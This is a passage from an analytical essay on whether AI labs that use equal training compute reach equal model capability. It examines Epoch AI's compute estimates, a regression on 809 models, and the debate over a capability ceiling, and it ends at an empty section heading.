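The three β values are the same for every family. The constant α_ik is the family's efficiency at turning training into that skill, and it includes the effects of everything the other terms leave out, such as data quality. If two families train models of the same size on the same number of tokens, the gap in a skill is the difference between their α values, however large the models are.

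Maia Polo and colleagues fitted this to models from 30 families on 12 benchmarks, then predicted the scores of larger models from the smallest member of each family. The predictions were often better than those from simpler formulas based on total compute. Giving every family the same efficiency worked nearly as well on some benchmarks, as one would expect if labs' recipes were about equally good for those tasks, but not on others.

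The fit also suggests that two labs with equal compute could train models with different strengths. Reasoning depended mainly on the number of parameters, whereas knowledge depended strongly on both parameters and tokens. A lab that trained a smaller model on more text might therefore match a rival in knowledge but not in reasoning. Instruction following depended more on post-training than on parameters or tokens.

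### Later tests on thousands of models

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied the principal component method to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The first component explained at least 73% of the variation, close to Ruan and colleagues' figure. Kearns argues that this component mostly reflects model size rather than a capability in its own right.

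The evidence for that is mixed. In one typical fit, parameter count explained 53% of the variation in the first component, and it explained between 12% and 52% on individual sets of questions. After removing the effect of size, the average correlation between question sets fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so among models of the same size, those that did well on one set still tended to do well on others. Differences in training tokens and recipes could explain this, but Kearns used only parameter counts. A small model trained on a lot of text would look unusually capable for its size even if its capability were typical for its compute.

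Kearns proposed an alternative in which size influences several separate abilities and each set of questions has its own measurement error. On sets of questions left out of the fit, this alternative had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the principal component method and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between 1.16 and 1.47 was not statistically significant.

Compute predicts the best benchmark scores more reliably than typical scores. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for about 7,000 open models from 2022 to 2026, most of them post-trained. They estimated the score that only about 2% of models exceed at each level of pre-training compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score was 70% on BIG-Bench Hard, 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 42% on GPQA.

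They then checked whether these upper limits held for later models. For four of six benchmarks, including those three, the share of newer models above the limit was within two percentage points of the intended 2%. On hard mathematics problems, newer models exceeded the limit more often. In a separate fit by parameter count, the upper limit in mathematics for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% over the period. At least in mathematics, models of the same size trained a few years apart were not equally capable.

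Zhang and colleagues often found that a base model trained with more compute scored lower than one from another family trained with less. The upper limit on scores rose with compute much more consistently. This is partly expected, because the limit is based on the best of many models and so doesn't reflect weaker training recipes. Two labs with equal compute have the same upper limit, but one may score well below it.

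In a repeat of the principal component analysis, three components explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first clearly rose with compute. Compute is therefore most strongly linked to a model's general level of capability, and models from labs with equal compute may still have quite different strengths.

### The missing losses of closed models

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that anyone can download, because measuring bits per character requires the probability a model assigns to every token of a chosen text. None of these studies reports bits per character for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI published a loss for GPT-4, but it can't replace the missing figure because it was measured on OpenAI's internal code. Probabilities from a finished chatbot would also be a poor substitute, because post-training changes them.

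Without those losses, researchers cannot test the relation between loss and capability across all the models near GPT-4's level. They can test it on Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5-72B, because Meta and Alibaba released the parameters. To include the others, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to run their base models on the same recent text and publish the losses.

Test leakage is also harder to check in closed models. Zhang and colleagues looked for it by comparing models' scores on a 2025 mathematics competition with their scores on an older set of problems. Models released after the competition did slightly better on it than their scores on the older problems predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This makes a large distortion on this one test less likely, but leakage could still have raised scores by a few points, about the size of the gaps between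 the leading models of 2024.

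## Comparing labs by their estimated compute

Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can measure the loss of their base models, but several researchers estimate how much compute those models took to train. Readers can use these estimates to compare compute with capability directly. But for about half of the ten models near GPT-4's level, the best-known compute estimate is based on the model's benchmark scores, so it isn't evidence of how compute relates to scores.

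### Compute figures inferred from benchmark scores

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a level that matters under the EU's AI Act. When a developer discloses the number of parameters and tokens, or the hardware and the length of the run, Epoch AI calculates compute from those. For the rest it often works backwards from performance:

1. It collects benchmark scores for models whose compute is known.
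2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute.
3. It reads off the compute at which the curve reaches the undisclosed model's score.
4. It takes the median of the results across benchmarks.

Epoch AI imputed the compute figures for Claude 3 Opus (1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10²⁵), Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6 × 10²⁵) and GPT-4o (3.8 × 10²⁵). GPT-4 Turbo (2.2 × 10²⁵) and GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10²⁵) are in the same block of the list with no other basis given, so their figures are probably imputed too. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0 × 10²⁵) and Mistral Large 2 (2.1 × 10²⁵), Epoch AI combined imputation with evidence about hardware.

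Suppose a new model's scores lie where the curves reach 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI would then estimate its compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whether the developer used 5 × 10²⁴ with an excellent training recipe or 10²⁶ with a poor one. In both cases, a comparison with GPT-4 would show equal compute and equal capability, because the estimate was made by assuming the relation that the comparison is supposed to test. Epoch AI describes such estimates as fairly speculative, but they are reasonable for its purpose of finding models that may exceed a threshold.

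Performance also affects which models are on the list and how much compute they are estimated to have used. To find large models from lesser-known developers, Epoch AI searched leaderboards for scores at least as good as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. This search could easily miss a company that used 10²⁵ FLOP and got a bad model. The start-up Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be about 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI raised the figure to 1.0 × 10²⁵, partly because the model performed better than Inflection-2.

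The other evidence about closed models is much less precise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI used a similar comment about Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate that model's training compute at between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o. But if OpenAI trained it on 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months at 40% of their peak speed, the total would be about 10²⁶ FLOP. Reports of the number of Google chips used to train Gemini 1.0 Ultra range from about 57,000 to 77,000. Three to six months of training at 40% of peak speed would give between 5 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

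The closed labs plausibly used similar amounts of compute, but nobody outside them has measured it. In a note to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, and gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as examples. But the cost-based estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranges from half to nearly five times GPT-4's compute, and Epoch AI's list has no figure for o3.

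### Scores of models with independent compute figures

Testing the prediction requires compute figures that were not derived from performance. On Epoch AI's list, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, xAI's Grok-2, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Inflection-2 meet this condition. Mistral Large, the predecessor of Mistral Large 2, also qualifies, because its estimate comes from the cost of training. The table adds three smaller models whose compute Epoch AI treats as known. The scores are from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses a different edition of the capability index, so some differ by about a point from those given earlier. Nemotron-4 340B and Inflection-2 are not in the index.

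| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Index score (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens | 127.7 (114.7–131.0) |
| Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Training time, hardware, company statements | 130.4 (122.0–131.9) |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and training time | 125.8 (114.6–132.7) |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens | – |
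| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Training cost and chip rental price | 120.9 (107.9–124.4) |
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Reported by Inflection AI | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | Treated as known | 129.3 (119.8–131.6) |
| Qwen2-72B | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Treated as known | 125.3 (112.0–127.7) |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | Treated as known | 125.5 (115.9–128.8) |

An independent estimate can still be imprecise. The one for GPT-4 depends on leaked data, which suggest that about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips ran for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Each chip has a peak speed of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so together they could have done 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 95 days. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ therefore implies that OpenAI got about a third of the peak speed. The total would be 1.6 × 10²⁵ at a quarter of peak speed and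 2.9 × 10²⁵ at 45%.

GPT-4, Grok-2 and Llama 3.1 405B are within a factor of 1.8 of one another in compute and within 4.6 index points in score. Meta's three Llama 3.1 models share a recipe, so their scores can be used to estimate how much difference compute makes. The 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions score 115.5, 125.1 and 127.7, a gain per doubling of compute of about three points between the two smaller models and about one point between the two larger ones. At those rates, a factor of 1.8 should separate two labs by one to three points. Llama 3.1 405B is 1.9 points above GPT-4, as expected, but Grok-2 is 2.7 points above Llama with slightly less compute. The two 2023 versions of GPT-4, which presumably came from the same pre-training run, are 4 points apart, so a difference of this size between labs doesn't need much explanation.

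These three models fit the prediction, but in the rest of the table, similar capability did not require similar compute. DeepSeek-V2, released 14 months after GPT-4, has almost the same score with about a twentieth of the compute. Qwen2.5-72B scores higher than Llama 3.1 405B with about a fifth of the compute. Mistral Large used more than ten times as much compute as DeepSeek-V2 and scored nearly five points lower. Across the seven models with scores, the correlation between the logarithm of compute and the index score is only about 0.3.

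That correlation would probably be higher in a fairer sample. The three smaller models are in the table because Epoch AI found them efficient enough to use as references for its imputation, and all three are more recent than GPT-4. The intervals are also so wide that the true order of almost any two models could be reversed. Still, an outsider who inferred from the equal capability of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 alone that their developers had used equal compute would have been wrong by a factor of about 20.

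### Epoch AI's hold-out test

We can test the prediction using the errors of the imputation method, but not using the imputed figures themselves. To check the method, Epoch AI left out models whose compute is known, fitted the curves to the others, and estimated each omitted model's compute from its benchmark scores. For the last three rows, it left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
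|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2-72B | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B (family left out) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 70B (family left out) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 times too high |
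| Llama 3 405B (family left out) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times too high |

Epoch AI reports a mean error of a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

If equal compute always gave equal capability, the compute estimates would be exact apart from benchmark noise. DeepSeek-V2's estimate was 4.6 times too high, which means it performed as well as a typical reference model with 4.6 times its compute. The mean error is therefore a rough measure of how far individual models deviate from the common curve. If one model outperforms the curve by a factor of 2.2 in compute and another underperforms it by the same factor, the second would need nearly five times as much compute as the first to match it.

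*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) can be used to convert these differences in compute into differences in benchmark scores. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, rises by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest MATH problems it rises by about 17 points, with much more scatter. At these rates, a 2.2-fold difference in compute corresponds to about 4 points on the science questions and 6 on the mathematics, and a fivefold difference to about 8 and 12. The 18-point GPQA gap between the leading models that Meta compared in 2024 is larger than any of these.

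Some of the error must come from the curves and the benchmarks rather than from differences between recipes. When Epoch AI left out the Llama 3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model looked half as efficient as the references and the 70-billion-parameter model three times as efficient, although Meta trained both in nearly the same way.

The choice of reference models also makes the spread look too small. Epoch AI expected the undisclosed models to be efficient, so it used as references only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 series. That makes sense for estimating the compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it leaves the less efficient recipes out of the sample. The test also covers only seven estimates for models from three developers.

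Curves fitted to older models also overestimate the compute used to train newer ones, because improved training methods let newer models reach the same benchmark score with less compute. Epoch AI declined to impute compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also leaves out reasoning models such as o1, because they gain performance from working at length on each question.

### A regression on 809 models

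A 2026 regression study measured the spread on a much larger sample of 809 models, released between late 2022 and early 2025 and not selected for efficiency. It estimates how much of the difference in their scores comes from compute, from progress that all developers share, and from the individual developer. The scores are from MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, corrected so that random guessing counts as zero.

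The regression equation is

log-odds of score = β₀ + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The log-odds of a score p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 60% has 0.41. This scale accounts for how little room a model with a score of 95% has to improve. The period effect compares three spans of time, and the developer effect compares ten main developers with all the others as one group. The model effect is whatever remains.

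The estimate of β is 0.79, with a standard error of 0.19, so a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. An effect of any other kind can be converted into a compute factor:

compute factor = 10^(effect / β)

Models from the last period have log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first at equal compute and from the same developer. Since a tenfold increase in compute raises log-odds by 0.79, shared progress had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)). Nearly all of this progress came between the first of the three periods, which ended in September 2023, and the second.

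The spread of the model effects matters most for the equal-compute prediction. Among the main developers, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of these effects is equivalent to a 41-fold difference in compute. The regression controls for developer, so this gap reflects differences between models from the same company. The table shows the effect of this gap on a model that starts at 60%.

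| Change | Effect on log-odds | Score, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the compute | +0.24 | 65.5% |
| Ten times the compute | +0.79 | 77% |
| Shared progress from first to last period | +0.69 | 75% |
| From 10th to 90th percentile of model effects | +1.27 | 84% |

The second figure in the first row comes from doubling compute, which adds 0.79 × log₁₀ 2 = 0.24 to the log-odds of 0.41. The resulting log-odds of 0.64 correspond to 65.5%. The 41-fold gap adds 0.79 × log₁₀ 41 = 1.27, which gives 84%. Given the standard error of β, the score after a doubling could be from 63% to 68%. Even at the upper end, a twofold difference in compute affects the score much less in this sample than the choice of which of a company's models to compare.

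Zhang and colleagues found a similarly wide spread with a different method. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the regression line gives a score of about 19% for a small developer's model from late 2024 or early 2025. Zhang and colleagues' upper limit, which only 2% of their models exceed, is 56% at the same compute, or about 51% if their figure still needs to be corrected for guessing.

Rival flagship models probably differ by less than these figures imply. About 770 of the models in the regression are variants of only 211 base models, and many of their makers had goals other than a high general-knowledge score. Good fine-tuning probably explains little of the spread, because Zhang and colleagues found that base models are already close to the upper limit on MMLU-Pro, but careless or narrow fine-tuning can lower a score. A company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a flagship model takes more care with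 it than with an experiment, and can withhold it if the result is poor.

The method of counting compute also widens the spread. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger trained model and training what was left on a modest amount of text. The regression uses an estimate of about 10^21.4 FLOP for it, which leaves out the training of the larger model. Google's Flan UL2 scored slightly lower with about 50 times as much compute. Epoch AI raises the same problem for models trained on text written by larger models, where it isn't clear whether the larger model's compute should count. Including the larger model's compute in such cases would make some of the most efficient models look ordinary.

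### Developer effects among large models

In the full sample, developers differ a great deal. Nvidia's effect is 1.41, equivalent to 61 times the compute of the small developers it is compared with, and Microsoft's is nearly the same. OpenAI's effect is equivalent to about 10 times their compute, Meta's to about 5 times and DeepSeek's to about 2 times. But most models in the sample are small, and the claim about rival labs concerns large ones.

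The study repeats the regression for the 61 models from main developers that used more than the median compute for that group. Here β is 0.47, with a standard error of 0.12, so doubling compute raises a model's score only from 60% to about 63%. The effects in the table are relative to Nvidia. The last column converts them into the scores that each developer's models would get with the same compute as a Meta model that scored 60%.

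| Developer | Developer effect (standard error) | Score if Meta's is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2.83 (0.28) | 77% |
| OpenAI | 2.73 (0.35) | 75% |
| Anthropic | 2.61 (0.33) | 73% |
| Microsoft | 2.49 (0.10) | 70% |
| Google | 2.45 (0.22) | 70% |
| DeepSeek | 2.43 (0.20) | 69% |
| 01.AI | 2.32 (0.21) | 67% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2.08 (0.08) | 61% |
| Meta | 2.03 (0.18) | 60% |

The three highest effects (xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic) differ by at most 0.22, which is less than any of their standard errors, so there is no detectable difference in efficiency between these companies in the regression. The gap of 0.70 between OpenAI and Meta is more suggestive of a real difference. However, each standard error applies to the comparison with Nvidia, and testing OpenAI against Meta would also require the covariance of the two estimates, which the published results don't include. Standard errors that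 group the data by developer also tend to be too small when there are only about ten developers.

These gaps are safer to read as scores than as compute factors, because the conversion depends on the slope β. The gap of 0.80 between xAI and Meta converts to a factor of about 50 with the small β for large models, but about 10 with the slope from the full sample.

The agreement among xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic is also less informative than it looks, because their compute figures are estimates by Alan Thompson, who maintains a public table of language models. Thompson (2026) describes several kinds of evidence behind the estimates, including prices, hardware, released open models, private information from labs, and results on benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro. Using benchmark results could create a milder form of the circularity of imputed compute. If a high MMLU-Pro score leads to a higher estimate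 of compute, some of a lab's extra efficiency is counted as extra compute, and its developer effect moves closer to those of other labs.

The estimates can also be far off. Thompson puts the likely range for a parameter count at half to one and a half times the stated value, and up to twice in the wider case. The token estimate starts from the parameter count and an assumed ratio of tokens to parameters, so a twofold error in parameters, if not corrected later, produces a twofold error in tokens and a fourfold error in compute.

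The strongest check on Thompson's estimates is Grok-3, whose estimated 3 trillion parameters later matched a public statement by xAI's chief executive. Other cases are less encouraging. Thompson's *Models Table* gives GPT-4 Turbo 70 billion parameters, but Bojie Li of Pine AI, whose results Thompson reproduces, estimated about 630 billion, with a 90% interval from 211 billion to 1.9 trillion. Li based the estimate on how many obscure facts the model could recall, which may overstate the size of a model that stores facts efficiently, but even the low end of the interval is about three times the figure in Thompson's table.

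An overestimate of compute makes a developer look inefficient, and this probably happened to DeepSeek. *Models Table* counts all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. The regression study puts DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches six operations per token for each of the 685 billion parameters in the table, over the 14.8 trillion training tokens DeepSeek reported. But only 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, so the actual compute was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, lower by a factor of 18. With the slope from the full sample, the overestimate makes DeepSeek-V3 look about 1.0 worse in log-odds. This would help explain why DeepSeek has the lowest effect of the ten main developers in the full sample, even though DeepSeek-V2 was the most efficient model in Epoch AI's hold-out test.

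Nvidia's position changes even more, from the highest developer effect in the full sample to by far the lowest among large models, where every other developer is at least 2.0 higher. A developer's effect therefore can't be assumed to be the same for its small and large models. The sample of the largest models is also small, with 61 models from ten developers.

Some of the study's checks supported its results. Developer effects stayed similar when the researchers replaced the three long periods with quarters or a smooth time trend, so they are less likely to reflect only the timing of each company's model releases. The researchers also found no significant change in β over time.

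### How much of the frontier's progress came from compute

The study's best-known result is that higher training compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. This result compares the best model at the start of the period with the best at the end, which used about 5,000 times as much compute, so it does not test the equal-compute prediction. When two labs use equal compute, the compute term in the regression is the same for both, and any difference in their scores must come from the other terms. Compute could therefore account for nearly all progress over three years even if labs with equal compute had very different scores.

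Even as a statement about progress over time, the result depends heavily on a single compute figure. The published breakdown compares Llama 2 70B, with a corrected score of 30.2%, to GPT-4.5, with 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. The study attributes +2.9 to compute, +0.7 to shared progress, +0.3 to OpenAI's advantage over Meta and −1.3 to the model effects. Because compute accounts for more than the whole gain, the terms add up only if GPT-4.5 is a strangely inefficient model.

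The study puts GPT-4.5's training compute at 10^27.6 FLOP (about 4.0 × 10²⁷), roughly 60 times the 6.4 × 10²⁵ on Epoch AI's list. *Models Table* lists the model at 4.5 trillion parameters. By the usual count of six operations per parameter per token, a model of that size would have needed nearly 150 trillion training tokens to reach the study's figure, more than nine times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on.

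Epoch AI's lower figure is probably imputed, so using it would almost guarantee that GPT-4.5 looks normal. Hardware provides a better check. In its spending analysis, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 35% of peak speed, those chips would have performed between 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By this measure, the study's figure is at least eight times too high, and Epoch AI's listed figure is somewhat too low.

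The next table was calculated from the study's published coefficients and is not one of the study's own results. The calculation changes GPT-4.5's compute and adjusts the model effect to offset that change. It keeps β at 0.79 and leaves shared progress and the developer effects unchanged.

| Compute assumed for GPT-4.5 (FLOP) | Part due to compute | Share of the total gain | Model effects |
|---|---|---|---|
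| 4.0 × 10²⁷ (the study) | +2.9 | 115% | −1.3 |
| 4.9 × 10²⁶ (hardware, high) | +2.2 | 87% | −0.6 |
| 1.1 × 10²⁶ (hardware, low) | +1.7 | 66% | −0.1 |
| 6.4 × 10²⁵ (Epoch AI's list) | +1.5 | 59% | +0.1 |

With the hardware range, compute explains between two thirds and nearly nine tenths of the gain, so it remains the largest single cause. The study's claim holds at the top of that range but not at the bottom. Holding β fixed is a simplification, because the true slope is steeper than 0.79 if the data also overstate the compute of other large closed models. A corrected regression would then give compute a larger share than the table does.

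The researchers also reran the breakdown without the estimated figures for closed models, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the best model at the end of the period, with a score of 73.2%. Compute contributes +1.5, shared progress +0.7, the developer effects −0.3 and the model effects −0.7. These add up to 1.2, but the printed total is 2.5. That looks like a copying error, since the GPT-4.5 breakdown has the same total and the difference between the two models' scores implies a rise of 1.8. If 1.8 is right, compute accounts for about 82% of the gain, which is in line with the claim.

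But this rerun uses a compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 that counts every parameter. With 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the same slope, compute would contribute only about 0.5 of the 1.8, or roughly a quarter, and the model effects and shared progress would account for most of the rest. Finding the actual share would require rerunning the regression with active parameters for all mixture-of-experts models. The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because its data do not cover the compute they use while answering. When these models were included, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

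## Why similar capability cannot tell a ceiling from matched inputs

Suppose every lab published its compute figures, and several labs turned out to have trained equally capable models with equal compute. That would support the equal-compute prediction, but it wouldn't show what happens when a lab uses far more compute. Capability might still rise with compute, and the models might be similar because the labs' inputs matched. Or capability might have levelled off, so that extra compute would hardly have helped any of the labs. Commentators drew both conclusions from the models of 2023 and 2024, often from the same facts.

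### Two curves through the same scores

Let E be effective compute, and let S be a score on Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scores about 126. Within Meta's Llama 3.1 family, each doubling of compute adds one to three points, so two points is a reasonable middle value. A curve that keeps rising at that rate is

S = 126 + 2 × log₂(E / (2 × 10²⁵))

A curve with a ceiling at GPT-4's level is the same up to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and stays at 126 from there on.

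Suppose two labs have equally good recipes, but lab A uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and lab B uses 4 × 10²⁵. The rising curve gives them scores of 126 and 128, and the ceiling curve gives both 126. Epoch AI's intervals correspond to a standard error of about 2 points per model, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. Even if the rising curve is correct, lab B would score below lab A about one time in four.

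To measure how strongly a result favours either curve, divide its probability under the ceiling curve by its probability under the rising one. If the errors are normally distributed and lab B scores d points above lab A, that ratio is

P(d | ceiling) / P(d | rising) = exp((1 − d)/4)

An exact tie favours the ceiling by 1.28 to 1, so someone who began with even odds would now give it a probability of 56%. A two-point lead for lab B favours the rising curve by 1.28 to 1, which lowers the ceiling's probability from 50% to 44%. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B are almost exactly such a pair. Llama's lead of 1.9 points favours the rising curve by 1.25 to 1, but Meta's newer recipe alone could explain that lead.

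Adding more labs at the same level of compute would not help much. Ten labs with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each would give a precise estimate of the curve's height at that point, but not of its slope. There could also be a ceiling at a higher level of compute. If the curve flattened only at 10²⁶ FLOP, labs A and B would get exactly the same scores as if it kept rising.

Variation in compute does separate the curves. The table compares lab A with a lab that has more compute and an equally good recipe. The last column shows how strongly the result would favour the correct curve if the scores matched that curve exactly.

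| Compute relative to lab A | Lead on the rising curve | Lead on the ceiling curve | Odds in favour of the correct curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.0 points | 0 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 5 times | 4.6 points | 0 | 4 to 1 |
| 10 times | 6.6 points | 0 | 16 to 1 |
| 30 times | 9.8 points | 0 | about 400 to 1 |

Training recipes differ in practice, which weakens the test. In Epoch AI's hold-out test, models deviated from the common curve by an average factor of 2.2 in compute, equivalent to about 2.3 points here. If each model has that much extra scatter, the odds for a tenfold difference fall from 16 to about 3.

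### Other reasons for similar scores

Labs can also get similar scores for reasons that have little to do with either curve, the simplest being that the benchmark is saturated. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use, a capability gap that produces a 10-point difference between two models scoring around 50% produces a difference of about 4 points around 90% and less than 2 around 96%. If saturation is the reason, harder tests should show larger differences, as GPQA did for the four leading models that Meta compared in 2024.

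A lab can also train on a rival's outputs, which is called distillation. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle, sped up by distillation, in which one lab moves ahead with new research and the others work out what it did, copy it and close the gap. If distillation is the main cause of the similar capability, followers should need less compute than the leader, stop close to its level and share some of its mistakes. But OpenAI had no stronger rival to copy, so distillation can't explain why its own next models were only slightly better than GPT-4.

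Cloutier and colleagues say that the best models up to 2024 did not get much beyond GPT-4 mostly because OpenAI chose to make GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o cheaper and faster rather than stronger. If so, prices and model sizes should fall while scores hold steady, and a lab that spent its savings on a larger model should be able to do better. Their account is plausible, but they offer no internal evidence of OpenAI's intentions.

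Finally, a lab may keep working until its model matches the leading one, and only then announce it. The announced models will have similar scores even if their budgets and methods were very different, and the weaker attempts will go unreleased or attract little attention.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Ceiling | Labs with far more effective compute score no higher, even on hard tests |
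| Matched inputs | Scores spread out once budgets or recipes do |
| Saturated benchmarks | Harder tests separate the models |
| Training on a rival's outputs | Followers stop near the leader's level and share its mistakes |
| Choosing cheaper models | Prices fall at constant capability, and a larger model would be better |
| Releasing once a rival is matched | Budgets vary widely, and weaker attempts stay out of sight |

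Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, distillation could explain how followers caught up, while a preference for cheap models could explain why the leader stopped improving.

### The case for a ceiling

In April 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had argued in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", published *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. He plotted MMLU scores for successive OpenAI models and found very large improvements from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but little from GPT-4 to the latest GPT-4 Turbo, thirteen months later. Because scores near the top of a test have little room to rise, he also looked at Connections, a *New York Times* word-grouping game at which no model was close to a good human score. There too, GPT-4 was far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-4 Turbo was only modestly better than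 GPT-4.

Marcus also noted that five to seven recent models were on a par with GPT-4 and none was clearly ahead. He called the MMLU pattern tentative evidence. By November he was more certain. In *CONFIRMED*, he cited a report that OpenAI's next model, Orion, showed slower improvement. He also cited the investor Marc Andreessen, who had said the industry was adding chips at the same rate without the same gains in intelligence.

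According to Benzinga's *AI Capabilities Plateauing, Say Andreessen Horowitz Founders*, Andreessen recalled that GPT-3.5 had once been well ahead, said that six models were now on a par with it, and concluded that they were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". The similarity alone does not establish a ceiling, because six labs at the same point on a rising capability curve would also have similarly capable models.

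Marcus's use of Connections is a good answer to the saturation objection, but both of his comparisons plot capability against release date when they would need to plot it against compute. GPT-4 used about 65 times as much training compute as GPT-3. There is no compute figure for GPT-4 Turbo that is independent of its benchmark scores. Marcus suspected that GPT-4 Turbo was a failed attempt at GPT-5, whereas Cloutier and colleagues describe it as a cheaper GPT-4, and the public scores fit either account. If Marcus is right, a large increase in compute produced little improvement, which would be real evidence of a ceiling, but if Cloutier and colleagues are right, the comparison provides almost no evidence about one.

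The phrase "diminishing returns" adds to the confusion. In a November 2024 comment on Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, the pseudonymous writer gwern pointed out that returns to scale had diminished from the start, and that developers had designed their models using power laws that describe exactly how fast they diminish. On the rising curve above, each extra point already takes about 40% more compute than the one before. In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, gwern proposes using the phrase only for results worse than the known power laws predict. Marcus's comparisons don't test for that, because they include no prediction of how well GPT-4 Turbo should have done.

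The reports about Orion might have met that standard if they had contained more detail. Bloomberg, which the Econlib article quotes, reported that Orion had missed OpenAI's desired performance and had done badly on coding questions it had not seen in training. Gwern listed several things that could have gone wrong:

- Training might have become unstable.
- The model might have trained normally but ended with a higher loss than the scaling laws predicted.
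- OpenAI might have used too little compute for a large gain. The jumps between earlier generations took about a hundredfold increase, and after a tenfold one the improvement could look slight.
- The loss might have fallen as predicted without better results on benchmarks such as GPQA.
- Benchmark scores might have risen without users finding the model more useful.

A disappointing model would be a problem for scaling itself if its loss were higher than predicted for its compute, but not if it had been trained with too little compute, since developers could add more. People could not tell from second-hand accounts which was the case.

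The rising curve does not rule out a weaker form of the ceiling claim. At two index points per doubling of compute, a gain of 20 points, the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the compute. GPT-4 reportedly cost around $100 million to train, so using a thousand times its compute would cost about $100 billion with the same methods and prices. A level that a method can pass only at such a cost is a ceiling for practical purposes, and Marcus's warnings about the economics of AI companies depend only on a ceiling of this kind. However, the calculation assumes that training recipes stop improving.

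Marcus's deeper objection is about reliability. He doubts that scaling will ever stop models from inventing facts or making absurd mistakes, and similar benchmark scores are not evidence of whether it will.

### The case for matched inputs

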